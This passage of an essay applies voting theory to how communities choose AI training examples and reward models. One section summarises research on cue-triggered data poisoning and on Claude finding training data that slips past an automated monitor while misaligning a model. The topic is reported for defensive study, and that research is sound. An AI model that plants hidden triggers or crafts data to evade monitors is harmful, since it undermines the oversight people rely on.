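- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority preferences form a ranking, and some choice of weights can reproduce it, the scores must do so.

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model with such scores can violate both requirements, even if every voter ranks every reply. The same is true of a broad family of related training methods.

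A model can go wrong on replies outside its training data, as this example adapted from theirs shows. Two thirds of the voters like detail and care twice as much about courtesy. The other third dislike detail and don't care about courtesy. Developers train the model on voters' rankings of replies F, G and H, then use it to score J and K.

| Reply | Detail | Courtesy | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Learned score |
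|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.94 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.47 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| J (new) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| K (new) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.47 |

The two groups rank F, G and H in opposite orders. The best fit spaces the three scores evenly. The model can do this using detail alone, so it gives courtesy no weight. Every voter prefers J to K, but the model gives K the higher score.

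Adding a comparison of J and K to the data would help here, but it wouldn't work in every case. In the proof by Ge and colleagues, the model puts two replies in the wrong order even though voters have ranked that pair. The replies are almost identical, so the mistake barely affects how well the model fits the data.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can also fail when the score comes from a more flexible model, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer. They restore it for weighted sums by using comparisons that cover every possible combination of feature differences evenly, with all the differences the same size. Real datasets won't meet these conditions, but the result suggests that choosing which replies to compare may matter as much as choosing the formula.

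Pairwise majority consistency still fails with such data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that a community should want it there. If two camps disagree and one grows from 49% to 51%, the requirement makes the weights jump from one camp's view to the other's. Many people would prefer a compromise that shifts gradually. Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously. Pareto optimality therefore matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one reply is better on all of them.

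### Responses to the criticism

Xiao and colleagues argue that reward learning works so well, even though it can break such basic rules, because developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair. They prove that in this case, a model that can give any reply any score satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

This defence is limited because the "majority" on each pair is one person. In the nine-member example, a randomly chosen member would contradict the majority on P and R four times out of nine. The theorem guarantees that the scores are consistent with the recorded labels, but not that the labels reflect what the community thinks. Pareto optimality can also fail here, because if the recorded labels form a cycle, the model gives all the replies in it equal scores.

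Their second proposal seems more useful to a community. If several people judge each pair, developers can first take the majority verdict on each pair, then fit the scores to those verdicts. The scores then follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks replies by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. In the colour example, blue beats two rivals, red beats one and green beats none, so blue comes first. With complete rankings and unrestricted scores, this method satisfies both requirements. OpenAssistant did something similar by merging the rankings before training.

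Ge and colleagues prove, though, that when scores are weighted sums, no rule based only on majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers only the replies that some choice of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. This rule satisfies both requirements, provided that a weighted sum can reproduce each voter's ranking. They present it as a theoretical result and don't claim that it would train a better chatbot.

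In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption about voters. They add a correction to each reply's score so that the scores respect unanimous and majority preferences, and they keep the total correction as small as possible. If the preferences form cycles, they discard enough majority preferences to break the cycles but never a unanimous one. The corrections exist only for replies in the data, so a model can't use them on new replies. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which also penalizes the weights for each preference they get wrong without the corrections. The weights then get fewer preferences wrong on the replies in the data, though the corrections may have to be larger. On one set of real judgments, the resulting model violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a Bradley–Terry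 model.

Developers can also build the voting rule into the training method. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training formulas that approximate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' pairwise preferences.

### Whether to collect comparisons or scores

Comparisons, like rankings, avoid the problem of some voters scoring more strictly than others. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested comparisons against scores on various tasks with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Comparisons contained less random error per answer, and people usually made them faster.

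But each comparison typically carries less information. It has two possible answers, while a five-point scale has five.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) finds that comparisons don't lose their advantage as the list grows, even though ten replies need only ten scores but form 45 pairs. If the organiser collects the same number of answers either way, and spreads the comparisons evenly over the pairs, the error in the estimated qualities grows with the number of replies and shrinks with the number of answers at the same rate for both methods. The choice therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, and scores are better unless comparisons are sufficiently less noisy. An organiser can estimate the noise by giving a few volunteers the same replies twice, once to score and once to compare, and checking how consistent they are.

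This analysis assumes that each reply has one true quality for the voters to estimate. When voters want different things, comparisons can miss how strongly they care, however many votes are collected. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications and could mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 students find this a small nuisance, worth −1 point each, and the other 20 gain 10 points each. Mentioning the grant is then worth 1.2 points on average. If those 20 students gained only 2 points each, the average would be −0.4. In both cases, 80 students prefer not to see the information and 20 prefer to see it, so the comparisons would be the same.

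Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of learning from comparisons alone can always recover the order of the averages. Comparisons are enough under some conditions, for example when opinions vary in the same way around every reply's average. Scores could distinguish the two cases, but only if the students used the scale in the same way and reported honestly.

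## Choosing examples whose effects depend on one another

When a forum chooses a set of examples, its members may care about which examples appear together, but they can't express this on a ballot that asks about each example separately.

### A set that nobody chose

Suppose the forum is filling one page of its moderators' handbook and has three new replies to choose from, S, T and U. All three are good but long. Each member wants two of them on the page, but members disagree about which two. They all believe that if the page had three long replies, new moderators would skip it and the rest of the handbook, so they would rather leave the page empty than print all three.

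| | Reply S | Reply T | Reply U |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | include | include | leave out |
| Second member | include | leave out | include |
| Third member | leave out | include | include |
| Majority | include | include | include |

The forum ends up with the set that every member ranks last. This result is logically consistent, unlike the verdicts on blunt criticism and unrequested advice, because the forum has no policy against printing all three.

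*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that when people vote on several questions separately, the winning combination of answers can be the one that the fewest voters chose. The Condorcet cycle in the previous section is a special case, because a majority said yes to each of the three questions but no voter said yes to all three.

The ballots alone don't show whether the result is bad. Members might have cast these same votes and still been happy with all three replies as a second choice. Brams and colleagues stress that the paradox means only that the winning combination was nobody's first choice.

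They also show that voting on each reply separately is equivalent to having each ballot score every possible set. A set gains one point for each reply on which it matches the ballot and loses one point for each reply on which it differs. The set with all three replies gets one point from each member, a total of 3. The set with only S and T gets 3 points from the first member and −1 from each of the others, a total of 1. This scoring assumes that a voter finds a set nearly as good as their favourite if it differs on only one reply, but for these members such a set can be the worst of all.

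Brams and colleagues report that when Los Angeles County voted on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990, none of about 1.8 million ballots matched the county's results on all 28. This isn't surprising, since there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible combinations of yes and no. The three environmental proposals mentioned earlier are better evidence, because they had only eight possible combinations. The winning combination was the fifth most common among voters, while 26% supported all three proposals and 25% opposed all three.

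A milder version of this can happen with only two questions. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both. Another 36% voted only for the trade agreement and 32% only for the budget.

### Separable preferences

Voters have *separable preferences* if whether they want an example included doesn't depend on which other examples are included. The forum's members don't have separable preferences. For example, the first member would add U to a page that has only S, but not to one that has both S and T.

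When voters have separable preferences, the winning set can't be everyone's least favourite. Each voter's least favourite set is the exact opposite of their favourite, leaving out every reply they wanted and including every reply they didn't. A set that was everyone's least favourite couldn't win, because everyone would have voted the other way on every reply.

*Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter on referendums, gives a second guarantee. If one of the sets is a Condorcet winner and all voters have separable preferences, voting on each reply separately will select that set. A majority prefers the winning set to the set that differs from it only in whether it includes S. Since these voters' views of S don't depend on the other replies, the same majority votes for the winning set's choice when the forum votes on S alone. The same reasoning applies to every other reply.

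The chapter also shows that a single voter with nonseparable preferences can be enough to break this guarantee. In *A Problem with Referendums*, Lacy and Niou (2000) find that when some voters have such preferences, the result can lose to every other combination in a head-to-head vote. It can even be worse for everyone than every other combination, as in the forum's case. They give a real example of such a paradox from a vote on the internet.

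Separable preferences make up a tiny share of all possible preferences over many items, but people don't form preferences at random. Members who judge each reply only on its own merits will have separable preferences. Separability is a more plausible assumption for an archive of unrelated cases than for a short handbook, where space is limited and replies may repeat one another.

Even separable preferences don't guarantee a good set. Suppose length doesn't matter, and each member gains 1 point from each of the two replies they want but loses 3 points from the one they don't. If their votes put all three on the page, each member ends up with −1. They would all prefer an empty page, which gives everyone 0.

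Voters may also be unable to say whether they want one thing without knowing whether they will get another. In an example from *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* (Lang and Xia, 2009), five people decide whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two most want the pool alone, two most want the court alone, and one wants both. The first four like building both least. If everyone votes on each project according to their favourite combination, both projects pass by three votes to two. But someone who wants the pool only if there is no court can't give a simple answer to "Should we build the pool?" Lang and Xia point out that it is arbitrary to assume such voters will be optimistic, although some experiments support the assumption. A more pessimistic voter might reject the pool for fear of getting both.

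Scoring each reply separately wouldn't solve the problem. A member could honestly give S, T and U 8 points each, even though the three replies make a bad page together. To express that in scores, the member would have to score whole sets.

### What the remedies ask of voters

If the forum has ten candidate replies and can include any number of them, there are 1,024 possible sets. Even if it decides in advance to include exactly five, there are 252. Methods that let voters take combinations into account differ greatly in how much work they require.

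| Method | What each voter faces with ten replies |
|---|---|
| Separate votes, all at once | 10 yes-or-no questions |
| Separate votes in sequence | 10 yes-or-no questions, in up to ten rounds |
| A vote on whole sets | 1,024 sets |
| A vote on a shortlist of sets | as many sets as the organiser lists |
| A full conditional ballot | 1,023 yes-or-no questions |
| A conditional ballot on which each reply depends on at most two earlier ones | up to 35 yes-or-no questions |

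Voting on whole sets solves the problem in principle. Members could rank the sets, or use approval voting, in which they tick every set they find acceptable. None of the three members in the example would tick "S, T and U". Brams and colleagues suggest both methods, but think ranking becomes a burden with more than about eight sets. Asking only for each member's favourite is easier, but Lang and Xia warn that with many sets and few voters, no set may get more than one vote.

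A shortlist keeps the task manageable but gives power to whoever draws it up. This matters less if the replies fall into unrelated groups. For example, ten replies in five unrelated pairs require only five votes on four options each.

Voting in sequence works well in the forum's example. If the first two votes put S and T on the page, every member will vote against U. If T fails, every member will vote to add U alongside S. The page ends up with two replies whatever the order, but the order can affect which two, because the first reply voted on always gets in.

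Two rounds of voting, rather than one for each reply, are enough to avoid the worst result. As *Trouble in Direct Democracy* explains, the forum can vote on all but one of the replies together, announce the results, and then vote on the last one. The final vote is a choice between two complete sets, so a majority must prefer the winner to the other set, which means the winner can't be everyone's last choice.

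That guarantee is weak when there are many sets. Lang and Xia give an example in which voters answer three questions in sequence, each voting for the answer in their favourite outcome. Every voter prefers half of the possible outcomes to the result. Most vote yes on the first question because they hope for particular answers to the other two, which they don't get.

Lang and Xia therefore look for an order of questions in which nobody's answer depends on a later question. A group choosing a dinner menu can pick the main course before the wine, since many people want red wine with meat but few choose their meat to suit the wine. This condition is much easier to satisfy than separability, but the same order must work for every voter. No order works for S, T and U, because every member's view of each reply depends on whether the other two are both on the page.

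A conditional ballot collects the answers in advance. With two replies, it has three questions: whether to include S, whether to include T if S is in, and whether to include T if S is out. The number of questions roughly doubles with each further reply, reaching 1,023 for ten. The forum can shorten the ballot if it knows which replies affect one another. Lang and Xia use conditional preference networks, which are diagrams of these dependencies with a small table of preferences for each item. If each reply depends on at most two earlier ones, ten replies need no more than 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35 questions.

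Members could also bargain or revise their votes. Lacy and Niou find that vote-trading, like sequential voting, prevents voters from choosing a set that loses to every other set. They think both are easier in legislatures than in referendums. In iterative voting, members can change their ballots for a fixed period while they watch the running totals. If the first member sees that all three replies are about to get in, they can withdraw their vote for S, leaving T and U on the page. Computer simulations suggest that this often improves on the result of a single round and rarely worsens it, but according to the textbook chapter, no referendum is known to have used it.

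### Agreeing on cases but not on the rule

Suppose the forum agrees on a set of examples and wants moderators or a chatbot to apply them to new posts. Every member accepts three replies that are courteous and short, and rejects two that are rude and long. One member thinks courtesy is what matters, and another thinks brevity is.

| | Courteous? | Short? | Courtesy rule | Brevity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
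| Three accepted replies | yes | yes | accept | accept |
| Two rejected replies | no | no | reject | reject |
| A new reply | yes | no | accept | reject |

The vote was unanimous on every example, but the members disagree about the new reply. This can be an advantage for an archive, since people can agree on cases even when their principles differ. But a chatbot trained on the archive still has to respond to the new case, and the votes don't determine how it should respond.

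Two more rules fit the five examples. Under one, a reply must be both courteous and short, and under the other, it only needs to be one or the other. If the forum accepts a courteous, long reply, only two of the four rules still fit, whereas more examples like the first five would rule out none of the four. So the forum learns most from voting on cases where plausible rules give different results, and an organiser looking for clear, uncontroversial examples may leave these cases out.

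The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of reply, and verdicts on half of them would still leave 2⁵¹² rules that fit those verdicts. Anyone who learns from examples must therefore assume that some rules are more plausible than others.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies a learner that has a list of candidate standards but doesn't know which one makes the demonstrations good. The number of demonstrations it needs to perform nearly as well as the demonstrator grows with the logarithm of the number of standards, so going from a thousand standards to a million only doubles that part of the requirement.

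The learner doesn't have to identify the right standard. Chakraborty and Ma also consider a stricter goal, in which one system must do nearly as well as the demonstrator by every standard on the list. For a system that gives one answer, the required number of demonstrations grows in the same way. The forum might therefore get an acceptable chatbot without deciding between courtesy and brevity. But the guarantee covers only prompts from the same source as the demonstrations. And if the demonstrator does badly by some member's standard, a chatbot that matches the demonstrator won't satisfy that member.

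When the demonstrator is imperfect, a system needs far fewer demonstrations if it can give two answers and users judge it by the better one. For example, if the demonstrator chooses the better of two replies only slightly more than half the time, a system that gives one answer needs many demonstrations to learn which reply is better. A system that gives two answers can offer both replies, though someone still has to pick the better one. Cutting the permitted error to a tenth takes about 10 times as many demonstrations with two answers, compared with about 100 times as many with one.

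### When each person judges only some cases

A community cannot ask every member about every case. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models a vote in which the organiser repeatedly draws a case at random, with important cases more likely to be drawn, and asks a random member for a verdict. Companies collect chatbot ratings in roughly this way. The organiser must then choose from a limited range of outcomes, such as the rules moderators could follow or the behaviours a chatbot could learn.

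Qiu measures an outcome by its average agreement with the population. For example, suppose two replies are equally important, and 80% of members would accept the first while 60% would reject the second. A rule that accepts the first and rejects the second scores 70%. The organiser sees only the rule's agreement with the sampled votes, and a very flexible rule could match those votes closely by chance but do badly on everything else.

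The theorem for yes-or-no cases uses the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the permitted rules are. It is the largest number of cases on which the rules can produce every possible combination of verdicts. If every permitted rule accepts replies up to some length limit and rejects longer ones, the VC dimension is 1, because the rules can accept or reject any single reply but none can accept a long reply and reject a shorter one. If the organiser can choose any combination of verdicts on ten cases, the VC dimension is 10.

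Let *d* be the VC dimension, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted rule's agreement with the sample is within ε of its agreement with the population, provided that the number of sampled votes is at least

*c* · *d* · (log *d* + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where *c* is a constant. Halving the error therefore takes a little more than four times as many votes. The theorem doesn't give a value for *c*, so an organiser can use it to see how the requirement grows but not to calculate an actual sample size.

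In Qiu's version of majority voting, the organiser picks the permitted rule that agrees with the most sampled votes. If ε is 3 percentage points, this rule's true agreement may be up to 3 points lower than its agreement in the sample, and the best rule's may be up to 3 points higher. The chosen rule is therefore at most 6 points worse than the best one.

This is reassuring for a forum that can't show every reply to every member, but it guarantees only average performance, so a rule can score well overall and still fail on a rare kind of post. The sample must also be random, which it won't be if volunteers choose the cases they feel strongly about. Because the score adds up agreement case by case, it doesn't reflect when a member likes two examples separately but not together. The model can limit the organiser to certain combinations of verdicts, but the organiser can't work out from the votes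 which combinations members would dislike.

Qiu proves impossibility results like Arrow's for cases that each have three or more possible answers to rank. These results hold even for samples, and one of them also covers linked cases.

### Training examples that interact

When a community trains a model on its chosen examples, the examples can also interact in ways that no voter intended. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on clean examples and "poisoned" ones, which carry an unwanted trait. In several experiments, the poisoned examples had little or no effect alone, but the model learned the trait once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. The trait then appeared mainly when a prompt contained a particular cue.

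In one experiment, training a small language model on bird names no longer in use rarely made it answer general questions in a nineteenth-century manner. After the researchers added bird names still in use, it did so 72% of the time when the cue was present, compared with 8% before. In an experiment with a harmful trait, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 7% to 16% when the cue was present and hardly changed when it was absent.

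Clarke and colleagues suggest that because the cue always appears with an ordinary task in the poisoned examples, the model can't tell which one goes with the trait. The clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the cue as the explanation. The choice between courtesy and brevity is similar. If the forum rejected a courteous, long reply, its five original examples would start to support the brevity rule, although nobody had changed their mind about any of them.

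The evidence comes from two small language models and an image classifier, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves. Earlier studies had found that clean data made no difference, weakened the unwanted effect or confined it to certain prompts. Clean examples generally had a stronger effect when they were more similar to the poisoned ones, and unrelated data often had no effect. If some examples carry an unwanted trait, a community that collects many examples of one kind of reply is therefore more exposed than one with a varied collection.

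Screening can also fail when someone is trying to get past it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude search for training data that would pass an automated monitor but still misalign a small research model. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The test was deliberately one-sided and covered one defence among several, so it doesn't measure how often harmless-looking data would have this effect by accident. The paper also cites earlier work in which facts that were each harmless on their own made a model broadly misaligned.

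A forum can still use votes on single examples to remove replies that its members consider bad. But members may unanimously approve every example and still disapprove of what a model learns from the whole set. To judge that, the forum has to train the model on the set and vote on its answers to new prompts, especially prompts where the rules it could plausibly have learned lead to different answers. The forum should repeat the test when it adds examples, even uncontroversial ones.

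Such a test can miss a trait that appears only when a certain cue is present. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that reveal where examples came from, such as a source's own template, before mixing data from several sources. They haven't tested whether this works.

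## Strength of feeling and the voters who keep losing

A member who finds a reply slightly too blunt and a member who thinks it would drive newcomers away cast the same vote to reject it. Rankings have the same problem, because a member who puts P above Q may prefer it slightly or strongly. The totals from a series of votes also don't show whether the same people lose every time.

### Identical ballots from different priorities

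The earlier student grant example showed that comparisons can't reveal how much more one group cares than another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that comparing replies can fail to reveal even one person's priorities.

The proof uses two systems whose replies differ on only two prompts. Suppose system M answers a medical question better, and system L writes a better birthday poem. Two people agree on this but disagree about how much each improvement matters.

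| | Value of M's better medical answer | Value of L's better poem | Preferred system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 1 | M |
| Second person | 1 | 3 | L |

Both people fill in the same ballot, choosing M's reply to the first prompt and L's reply to the second. A forum of people like the first should choose M, and a forum of people like the second should choose L, but a rule that uses only the ballots has to treat both forums the same way. Asking more members the same questions doesn't help, and accept-or-reject votes have the same problem.

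The theorem is about one developer whose priorities are unknown, not a group whose members disagree. It also applies to the two forums because everyone within each forum has the same priorities.

The standard training method tries to infer strength of preference from how often people choose one reply over another. Whitfill and Slocum object that this gives equal importance to fixing an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice, because nearly everyone prefers the better reply in both cases.

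One proposal is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one reply with another. These amounts can be added up, so one improvement worth $5 outweighs four worth $1 each. If the developer has accurate amounts for every pair of replies to every prompt, training for the highest total value always produces the developer's favourite among the available systems. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a given person.

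Whitfill and Slocum collected such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of replies. Annotators reported that this took about 6–10% longer than just picking the better reply. One experiment used two systems that differed on three prompts, so that annotators could also say which system they preferred as a whole. Training on the amounts favoured the right system in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and in those the figures were 92% and 33%. (If an annotator liked both systems equally, either choice counted as right.)

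The researchers also trained a full chatbot each way. Both versions favoured the annotators' preferred reply about half the time. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with larger amounts, the version trained on amounts scored 57% and the other 53%. The version trained on amounts did worse on style, at 56% compared with 67%, as one would expect from a method that gives small improvements less weight.

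### Can people's intensities be compared?

The annotators said what they would pay but didn't actually pay it. Even real payments would be hard to compare, since a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by a measure of how widely those amounts vary. This stops someone who names large sums from dominating, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care overall. An annotator who finds every choice trivial has about as much influence as one who finds them all serious.

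*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) notes that economists and moral philosophers have long shared Arrow's doubts about comparing strength of feeling between people. Members can also easily exaggerate how strongly they feel, and they gain by doing so whenever the rule averages the amounts they report. A fixed budget limits this, because a member who overstates one preference has less left for the others. It doesn't make honesty the best strategy, since a member can still gain by putting less of the budget on replies that will win anyway.

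On a less demanding ballot, voters mark whether a reply is slightly better or much better than its rival. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats these answers as ordered categories and learns from the data how large a difference in reward separates one category from the next. Its models predicted the strength of a preference to within one category about 85% of the time. This is a lenient test if there are only a few categories. The method also still assumes that people mean roughly the same thing by "much better".

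### OpenAI's survey and CoVal

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its chatbots should behave on contested subjects. Each participant ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and gave reasons. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

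OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants. They had also judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company is investing in.

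The survey also measured how strongly participants felt, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) reports the data. After ranking the four replies, participants rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion was that the reply should present arguments on both sides. A positive rating meant "do this", a negative one meant "avoid this", and the size showed how much the person cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. After the researchers removed unusable answers, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

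They score a reply by adding up a contribution from each criterion it meets:

contribution = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

They then divide the total by the highest achievable score for that prompt. A chatbot's overall score is its average across the prompts.

The fourth root gives extra raters some weight, but not much. If 16 people give a criterion a mean rating of 4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated 8. The mean also hides disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, it contributes nothing, the same as if all 16 had rated it 0.

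Criteria in the full list can conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot leave out religious commentary, while another is that it include relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues therefore made a shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria. A reply's score is the share of those criteria it meets.

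To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part in the original survey, to rank three replies to prompts from a set of 140. One reply was the original crowd's favourite, and the other two were rewrites of it, one guided by the criteria and one aimed only at general improvement. People preferred the reply with the higher score in slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers compared the scores with the crowd's average ranking for each prompt, scores from the full list put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and scores from the short list 76%. Scores can match the crowd better than they match its members because averaging smooths out individual disagreements.

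Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants, because it keeps the criteria with the strongest support. Its agreement with the crowd is not evidence that it lacks this bias, since the crowd's average ranking also favours common views. They recommend using the scores mainly for diagnosis. A chatbot trained to maximize them might satisfy the criteria only superficially, for example by writing long replies that work through a checklist.

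### A majority that loses most of the time

Suppose five members vote on three unrelated replies and care equally about each.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Verdicts the member agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | accept | reject | reject | 1 of 3 |
| Second member | reject | accept | reject | 1 of 3 |
| Third member | reject | reject | accept | 1 of 3 |
| Fourth member | accept | accept | accept | 3 of 3 |
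| Fifth member | accept | accept | accept | 3 of 3 |
| Majority | accept | accept | accept | |

Every reply passes three votes to two, but three of the five members disagree with two of the three verdicts. This is Anscombe's paradox, which *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) credits to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses these ballots to show that the opposite of the majority verdicts can win. If the forum voted on whether to accept or reject all three replies together, rejection would win three to two.

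Nine of the 15 votes are on the winning side, and the fourth and fifth members cast six of those nine. The example does not require a contradiction, or members who want some replies only in combination with others.

The paradox can't occur if the majorities average at least three-quarters of the vote. It requires more than half the voters to each lose on more than half the items, so more than a quarter of all votes must be losing votes. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports that the paradox also can't occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the items. The example meets neither condition, since its majorities average only 60% and the first two members disagree on two of the three replies.

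The forum could instead accept replies 1 and 2 and reject reply 3. Four members would then agree with two of the three verdicts, but the third member would agree with none. *The Price of Majority Support* suggests a general rule of this kind, which considers only the sets of verdicts that a majority of voters supports and chooses the one closest to the majority verdicts.

Strength of feeling makes such compromises harder. If all members give the replies the same weights, the forum can always find a set that doesn't lose to its opposite and that follows the majority on more than half of the total weight. Baharav and colleagues prove that when members use even two different weightings, every set that doesn't lose to its opposite may be much further from the majority verdicts.

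Some voting systems let people cast more votes on the questions they care about most. Storable voting lets them save votes for later questions. Quadratic voting gives them credits to buy votes, and each additional vote on the same question costs more than the last.

### Dividing the verdicts between groups

The three losing members in Anscombe's paradox agree on little. A minority that always votes together can do even worse. Suppose a forum has ten members, six who like blunt criticism and four who dislike it, and they vote on ten blunt replies. Under majority voting, the four lose all ten votes.

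In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) study rules that give a group of voters a share of the decisions in proportion to its size. One is the Method of Equal Shares, which reduces voters' remaining influence each time they get the verdict they voted for.

1. Each member starts with a budget of 1. A verdict costs the number of members divided by the number of replies, which here is 10 ÷ 10 = 1.
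2. For each reply, the members who want to accept it work out how to split the cost as evenly as their remaining budgets allow. The members who want to reject it do the same.
3. The rule adopts the verdict whose supporters can pay with the smaller maximum payment per person.
4. Those supporters pay, and the forum moves on to the next reply.

| | Payment from each of the six | Payment from each of the four | Who wins |
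|---|---|---|---|
| Replies 1–6 | 1/6 | 1/4 | the six |
| Replies 7–10 | no money left | 1/4 | the four |

The majority wins six votes and the minority wins four, but the minority's wins are all in the last four votes, whichever replies those are. Another rule, Sequential Phragmén, spreads the wins more evenly over time. Each verdict places a total load of 1 on its supporters, and the rule keeps the heaviest load on any member as low as possible. After the six win the first vote, each of them has a load of 1/6. A second win would raise that to 2/6, while a win for the four would give them only 1/4 each, so the four win the second vote.

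Proportional Approval Voting chooses the verdicts on all ten replies together. Each member contributes 1 point for the first verdict they agree with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the rule picks the set of verdicts with the highest total. If six verdicts go to the six members and four go to the other four, giving the six a seventh would add 6/7 of a point for them and subtract a full point for the four, so the rule keeps the 6 to 4 split.

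The Method of Equal Shares protects groups that agree in every round, but can fail a group that agrees only some of the time. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, three of eight voters agree in the first ten of 16 rounds and lose all ten, because the other five can always pay less per person from their voting budgets. By the time the five run out of money, the three no longer agree. Proportional Approval Voting also protects groups that agree in only some rounds, but it needs all the ballots in advance. Finding its best result can take too long in a large vote, though a faster version that improves one decision at a time has the same guarantee.

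Proportional rules don't necessarily prevent Anscombe's paradox. In the five-member example, accepting all three replies earns about 6.7 points under Proportional Approval Voting, while accepting only two earns 6, so the rule keeps the majority verdicts. The fourth and fifth members vote alike and hold 40% of the votes. Each of the other three gets the verdict they wanted on one reply out of three, which is more than a lone voter's 20% share.

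Chandak and colleagues also tested their rules on the Moral Machine data, which record people's answers to ethical dilemmas. They trained one model on each country's answers, then used the rules to combine the models' votes on new dilemmas. Combining votes spread satisfaction much more evenly than following a single model trained on all the answers, unless the countries had very similar preferences.

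### Proportional sets that contradict themselves

*Fair Public Decision Making* (2016) illustrates that when two people disagree on two questions, the proportional result is for each to win one, rather than for one person to win both. An agreed constraint can rule out this fair result.

For example, suppose reply V opens with a formal greeting and reply W with an informal one, and the forum's policy is to accept exactly one of them so that moderators have a clear standard. One member would accept only V and the other only W. To give each member one verdict they agree with, the forum must accept both replies or reject both, which breaks the policy. If the forum follows the policy, one member agrees with both verdicts and the other agrees with neither.

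This example is adapted from Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro's *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024). They modify the Method of Equal Shares so that it selects a verdict only if the remaining verdicts can still be consistent with it. In the forum's case, selecting "accept V" would force the forum to reject W. They prove that under some constraints no consistent result meets even a weak standard of proportionality, but they obtain approximate guarantees when each constraint links only two decisions, such as "if we accept this, we must reject that".

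A proportional archive can also be confusing even when it breaks no written policy. If the ten blunt replies are much alike, accepting six and rejecting four gives moderators no principle to follow. A chatbot trained on those verdicts might be blunt some of the time, or it might learn an accidental difference between the accepted and rejected replies. Proportional verdicts make more sense when people use each decision separately. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a department that hires one academic a year. A fifth of the staff could reasonably expect a candidate from their field every five years.

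Combining demonstrations from people with different aims can even make everyone worse off. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, prove that a system trained on all the demonstrations together can do worse on every aim than some other system, however much data it has. Suppose two couriers start at random points in a long corridor, and one always walks to the north end and the other to the south end. A system that copies one or the other with equal probability at each step wanders back and forth. It would make more deliveries to both ends if it walked to whichever end was nearer.

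To address this, they find the situations in which the demonstrators acted differently, keep the data from those situations separate, and share the rest. This produces one system for each demonstrator, and each person has to supply enough data only for the situations in which they differ. However, the community gets several systems and still has to decide who uses which.

### What averaging gives a minority

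Under averaging, a minority can affect every reply's average score without changing any decision. If the six members who like bluntness give each reply 10 quality points and the other four give it 0, the mean is 6. That is 4 points lower than it would be without the minority, but with a pass mark of 5, the forum still accepts all ten replies.

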